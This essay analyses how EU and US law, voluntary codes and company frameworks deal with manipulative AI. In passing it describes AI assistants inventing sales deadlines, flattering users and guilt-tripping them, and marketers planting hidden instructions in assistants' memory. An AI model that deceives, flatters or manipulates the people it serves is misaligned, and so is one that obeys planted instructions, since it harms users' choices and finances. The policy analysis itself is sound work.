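Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in seriously harmful ways. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how it interprets the ban. The guidelines aren't binding (Radel-Cormann, *Prohibited AI practices*, 2025).

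The ban applies to companies that put an AI system on the market or into service, or use one professionally. It applies only if the system uses a certain kind of technique, the technique distorts people's behaviour, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The technique can be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to see. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, often by exploiting a bias or weakness. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts that the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and that the European Parliament's amendments broadened it. The original version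 would not have covered the insurance assistant's midnight deadline, because the traveller could read it.

The Commission doesn't interpret "purposefully" as requiring intent. The ban could apply to a system that learned to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation earned good ratings from users, even if nobody wanted it to. EU law therefore accepts a central premise of the security argument, that an authority can recognise a breach without knowing what anyone intended. The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider took appropriate steps to prevent serious harm. To rely on that exception, a company whose assistant flattered people by accident would need good records of what it had tested for.

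A technique counts as distortion only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The Commission borrows much of its approach from consumer law. Authorities normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, but they can consider a particular person if the system tailored its manipulation to them. They need to prove only that the technique could distort decisions, not that anyone fell for it. Even accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decisions.

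The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To judge whether it is significant, authorities consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. They can also count effects that build up over time, which matters for a companion app that makes its user feel guilty every night.

The harm condition excludes a lot of ordinary manipulation. Suppose the traveller paid £40 more than she needed to. The Commission says the effect on each individual must be significant, so the ban might not apply even to an assistant that overcharged a million travellers by £40 each. If she bought a policy that didn't cover her heart condition and then had to pay a £60,000 hospital bill, the ban would be much more likely to apply.

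An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, deals better with the £40 case. Its blacklist of practices that are always unfair includes falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very limited time to get an immediate decision. No one has to show intent or serious harm. The EU adopted this rule in 2005 without mentioning AI, and it is narrow enough that an engineer could test for violations. The blacklist also bans paid placement in search results without clear disclosure, though it isn't obvious whether a chatbot's recommendation counts as a search result.

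Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It still requires distortion and significant harm, but authorities don't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to sell them unnecessary insurance. Loneliness doesn't qualify, because anyone can be lonely. The widower who talks only to his AI companion would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), unless his age made him vulnerable.

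### Hard cases for the ban

The Commission says the ban can cover a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, because such an app could cause significant harm, including suicidal behaviour. An app with a human-like character that merely keeps people more engaged is outside the ban, provided it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited could fall into either category. Their experiment measured how long people stayed after saying goodbye, but an authority would need to know what happened to users over several months.

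The Commission gives another example similar to the stop-smoking coach, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. It considers significant harm unlikely because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. It also says the chatbot makes no hidden attempts to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits, which is odd because subliminal techniques are hidden by nature. A security engineer would first ask whether the smoker had agreed to the techniques. The Commission asks about consent when it discusses a subliminal language course, and it could have done so here.

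The person who planted the hidden instruction may be the hardest to hold responsible. The marketing firms behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons neither sold nor ran the assistants, and it is debatable whether planting an instruction in someone else's assistant counts as using it. But the Commission expects the provider to take effective and verifiable measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse. After Microsoft's report, a provider could hardly claim that planted recommendations were unforeseeable.

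The duty to prevent foreseeable misuse is the part of the ban that most resembles security. The Commission justifies the ban on ethical grounds, as a way to protect autonomy and dignity and to stop AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools". The enforcement system comes from product safety, so the officials who apply the ban work within the same framework as those who take dangerous products off the shelves. That helps explain why the harm must be significant, since product regulators normally intervene when something is dangerous. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself will find the ban too narrow.

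### What is in force

The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine prohibited practices. The newest ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026 as part of the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments. The Omnibus also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but the manipulation bans are still in force.

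It is less clear who enforces them. The 2025 guidelines assign enforcement to national market surveillance authorities, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to those authorities. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm alert, reports that the Commission's AI Office also gained power over prohibited practices on 2 August 2026. Both may be right, because Article 75 of the Act lets the AI Office supervise a system if one company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The AI Office would then supervise ChatGPT, while national authorities would supervise a companion app that runs on another company's model. A user who wants to complain may not know whose model the app uses.

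The AI Office also enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it has strong formal powers to demand documents, test models and require changes. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and they also have to consider biological weapons and cyberattacks.

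### The Code of Practice

Providers of the most advanced models can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show they comply with the Act. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups listed in its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but providers must meet their legal duties under the Act whether or not they sign. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

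As CSET explains, a provider must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It singles out long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

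The Code lists manipulation beside cyber offence but treats it as a safety problem rather than a security failure. Its security commitment is about preventing people from stealing a model, or accessing or releasing it without permission. The drafters even chose "risk modelling" over "threat modelling", because the latter has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

Even so, the drafters took several useful requirements from security practice. Safety measures have to work when people are trying to defeat them. Providers must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Except in unusual cases, a provider can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days. Researchers need a fixed deadline like this when the provider is the manipulator. The provider must also give the AI Office its system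 prompt and at least five random samples from each relevant test.

Under these requirements, an official could read the sponsor's line in the insurance case if the provider had included it in the system prompt it submitted. But the chapter covers only models, not the products other companies build with them. It wouldn't apply if a travel company had built its own assistant on the provider's model and added the line itself, and it wouldn't apply to most companion apps.

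A bigger weakness is that each provider largely sets its own standard, because it has to define measurable levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. The AI Office can challenge a lenient standard, and a signature isn't conclusive proof that a company has complied with the law. But an office with 36 evaluators will find it hard to argue with every provider about how much manipulation is too much. The definition also leaves out a great deal. For example, an assistant that flatters millions of people because they like it probably isn't distorting their beliefs strategically, so the definition wouldn't cover it.

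### Consumer law in the United States

The United States has no federal law like Article 5, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without proving intent, and the states have similar laws. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

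The unfairness test suits manipulation quite well, since people can't easily avoid an influence they can't detect. The FTC also accepts that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. An assistant that overcharged a million travellers by $50 each would therefore be a plausible target in the United States, even though the EU's ban on manipulative AI might miss it.

Regulators have already used these laws against manipulative design. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made cancelling hard. The case was about interface design, but a chatbot that uses emotional appeals to keep a subscriber from leaving could have much the same effect as a long cancellation process.

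The newest state cases depend on what a company has said about its product. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

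These suits mainly allege that OpenAI deceived the public about ChatGPT, and they use the conversations as evidence that its claims were false. This approach is closest to the product-defect model. An attorney general can argue such a case without defining manipulation, but a company that promises less is harder to sue for breaking its promises.

Private plaintiffs have also sued over product defects. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including product-liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. This distinction could be very useful in manipulation cases, because a court could ask why an app makes leaving difficult without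 deciding which opinions a chatbot may express.

In the US, the FTC can also act against companies for poor security. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC argued that the company's poor security was an unfair practice. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that the FTC could bring such a case, even though criminals had committed the theft. An official could make a similar argument against a provider that knows sellers are planting instructions in its assistant's memory and does nothing to stop them.

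### What companies have promised

Google DeepMind has gone further than most AI companies in setting a threshold for harmful manipulation, but the threshold is still exploratory. King presents it as protection against misuse, so it follows a security model in which the attacker is someone outside the company. It doesn't fit a case where Google itself wants Gemini to favour an advertiser. DeepMind published everything other researchers need to repeat its experiments on people, so outsiders can check its results, but they can't make the company act on what they find.

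OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which describes how the company handles severe risks from its models. It said it would handle the risk through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of people who misuse its products. The framework's first version, from 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. In August 2024 OpenAI had rated GPT-4o's persuasive ability as "medium", just above the boundary with "low".

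Ten days later, OpenAI finished releasing the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The old category probably wouldn't have stopped the update. It would have blocked a release only if the model rated above "medium" for its ability to change people's minds, and a model can flatter people constantly without being unusually persuasive.

Removing persuasion from the framework matters more for accountability. While it was included, OpenAI had to give each major model a persuasion rating, and outsiders could ask why the rating had changed. A policy against political campaigning restricts what customers may do, but it doesn't require OpenAI to rate the model. No one outside OpenAI could prevent the removal, because the commitment was voluntary.

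The EU's Code partly reversed this a few months later. By signing it, OpenAI agreed to assess harmful manipulation for every model the chapter covers. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) also takes its four primary risk categories, including harmful manipulation, from the Code. Companies are probably more likely to keep measuring a risk if a regulator will ask for the results.

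### Does security make companies more answerable?

People who favour the security view often expect it to make companies more accountable. Their best evidence is data breach law. California began requiring companies to tell people about breaches in 2003, and every US state now has a similar law. A company that loses its customers' card numbers has to find out whose data it lost and write to them, rather than just resolve to take privacy more seriously.

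No general law requires the same for manipulation. Under such a law, the traveller might get a letter saying that her assistant favoured one insurer between 3 March and 9 April because of a hidden instruction. To send it, the provider would have to keep records of its instructions and the conversations they affected, which would also help a regulator or a court.

But the software industry is a discouraging model for what happens after a failure. Software makers have long used licences to disclaim responsibility for faults or to limit what they pay. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Delta's flights in July 2024, the airline put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract with Delta limited its liability to less than $10 million. Engineers had already been cataloguing vulnerabilities for decades when the US government proposed,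 in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, shifting more liability to companies that fail to make their software reasonably secure, but Congress didn't pass a law to do it.

In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive extends product liability to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Makers can't use a contract to exclude this liability. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. People can claim for injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, so the directive might help a smoker whose AI coach drove her into a diagnosed depression. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those of the traveller who overpaid for insurance.

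In an opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*, Ginis and Klein call for a project to defend the human mind, with a shared register of manipulation techniques and tests for flattery and persuasive power before a model's release. But they acknowledge another reason why the comparison with software may fail: software has owners who will pay to protect it, while nobody owns human attention in that way. A bank buys security because it loses money when thieves get in, but an AI provider may make money when its assistant manipulates people, so someone else has to make manipulation expensive for the provider.

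Calling manipulation an attack can also make the provider look like a victim. If a seller plants a line in an assistant's memory, the provider can truthfully say that someone attacked its system. An ethicist would still ask why the provider built an assistant that acts on text from strangers. The Wyndham case suggests that officials can raise this question under the law too, but only if they are willing to pursue the company as well as the attacker. Security analysis doesn't have to excuse the provider. Rescorla includes malicious model providers in his threat model and warns that they could give false or dangerous answers. His remedy is to ensure people have trustworthy providers to choose from, which would help users leave a bad provider but wouldn't hold that provider accountable for what it did.

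Secrecy is another problem. Companies often have good reasons to keep security work confidential. For example, publishing the exact test for planted instructions would help sellers get round it. But a provider could use the same argument to hide a test that its assistant failed. The Code protects commercial secrets, and the reports it requires go to the AI Office, so the traveller may never see them. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the details of a defence secret for a while but publish the rate of manipulation straight away. Knowing that an assistant invented deadlines in 2% of its replies wouldn't help an attacker much.

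The security approach is good at producing records and people who know how to check them, but it has a much poorer history of making companies pay. To get money from the provider, the traveller still depends mostly on consumer law and product liability, which will work better if it has kept the kind of records a security engineer would keep.

### The political objection

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that calling something a security issue changes how people may deal with it. In this process, which they call securitisation, a government or another influential speaker presents a problem as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as the nation. If the audience accepts this, it will tolerate emergency measures that it would normally reject. The three scholars generally thought it better to keep problems in ordinary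 politics, where people can argue about them.

Treating influence as a security threat is especially risky, because a government that has powers to protect people from manipulation might use them against its critics. In a 2009 agreement on information security, China, Russia and other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation counted the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems and "spiritual, moral and cultural" environment as a threat. That definition is so broad that it could cover a foreign newspaper.

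Democracies can also alarm people in this way. In April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board, which critics quickly compared to a ministry of truth. The department paused the board within three weeks and abolished it in August. The public rejected the security argument, but a more frightened public might have accepted it. The Code's phrase "strategic distortion" of beliefs could worry people who distrust the officials who will interpret it.

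The objection also applies to private life. A woman may enjoy an AI companion that says it misses her, and resent an engineer who classifies this as a vulnerability. If providers faced large fines for manipulation but no penalty for making their companions dull, they would probably remove a lot of harmless affection.

Much of this criticism is about national security, while the security engineering in this debate is usually more mundane. Helen Nissenbaum drew a similar distinction in *Where Computer Security Meets National Security* (2005). She contrasted the technical work of protecting computers and their users with a newer "cyber-security" that presents threats to networks as threats to the nation. A bank can check who is transferring money without declaring an emergency, and a provider can do the same when it compares deadlines with a price list. But the two kinds of security can be confused.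 The Code lists manipulation alongside biological weapons, which makes it easy to see persuasion as an emergency.

Narrow rules offer better protection than the choice of word. The rule against hidden sponsors, for example, restricts only what a company may secretly do through its own product, so no official has to decide which political party is right. People can still argue for anything under their own names, and users can still agree to hear from sponsors. Rules against "harmful influence" have none of these safeguards. The Commission partly recognises the danger. It excludes lawful persuasion from the manipulation ban, says that advertising isn't manipulative in itself and wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

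Ethical language doesn't prevent abuse either. Censors have banned books to protect public morals at least as readily as to protect the state. Whether a rule is framed in terms of ethics or security, people need to be able to read it, challenge decisions made under it in court and vote out the government that made it.

### The renaming of Britain's AI institute

Another criticism is that the word "security" narrows what people pay attention to. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias.

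His concern applies to manipulation. If an assistant pushed expensive loans mainly at people with foreign names, an institute that avoided questions of bias might measure how persuasive the assistant was but not whom it targeted. An institute with a security mandate could also prioritise dramatic cases with an obvious attacker, such as a foreign influence campaign, over a companion app that makes people feel slightly guilty every night.

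So far, the new name hasn't stopped the institute from studying manipulation. It worked with Oxford researchers on the contest between AI models and expert debaters, and it announced the RealityTest benchmark for AI disclosure. Both projects address risks that can arise without a foreign enemy or a criminal. How the government describes the institute's work probably matters more than the institute's name, since ministers could have excluded bias from a "safety" institute just as easily.

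The institute's lack of legal power limits it more than its name does. It depends on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily, and it can't fine them or order them to change an assistant. If its researchers found that a popular assistant was inventing deadlines, they could publish the result, but the traveller would need a consumer regulator or a court to get her money back.
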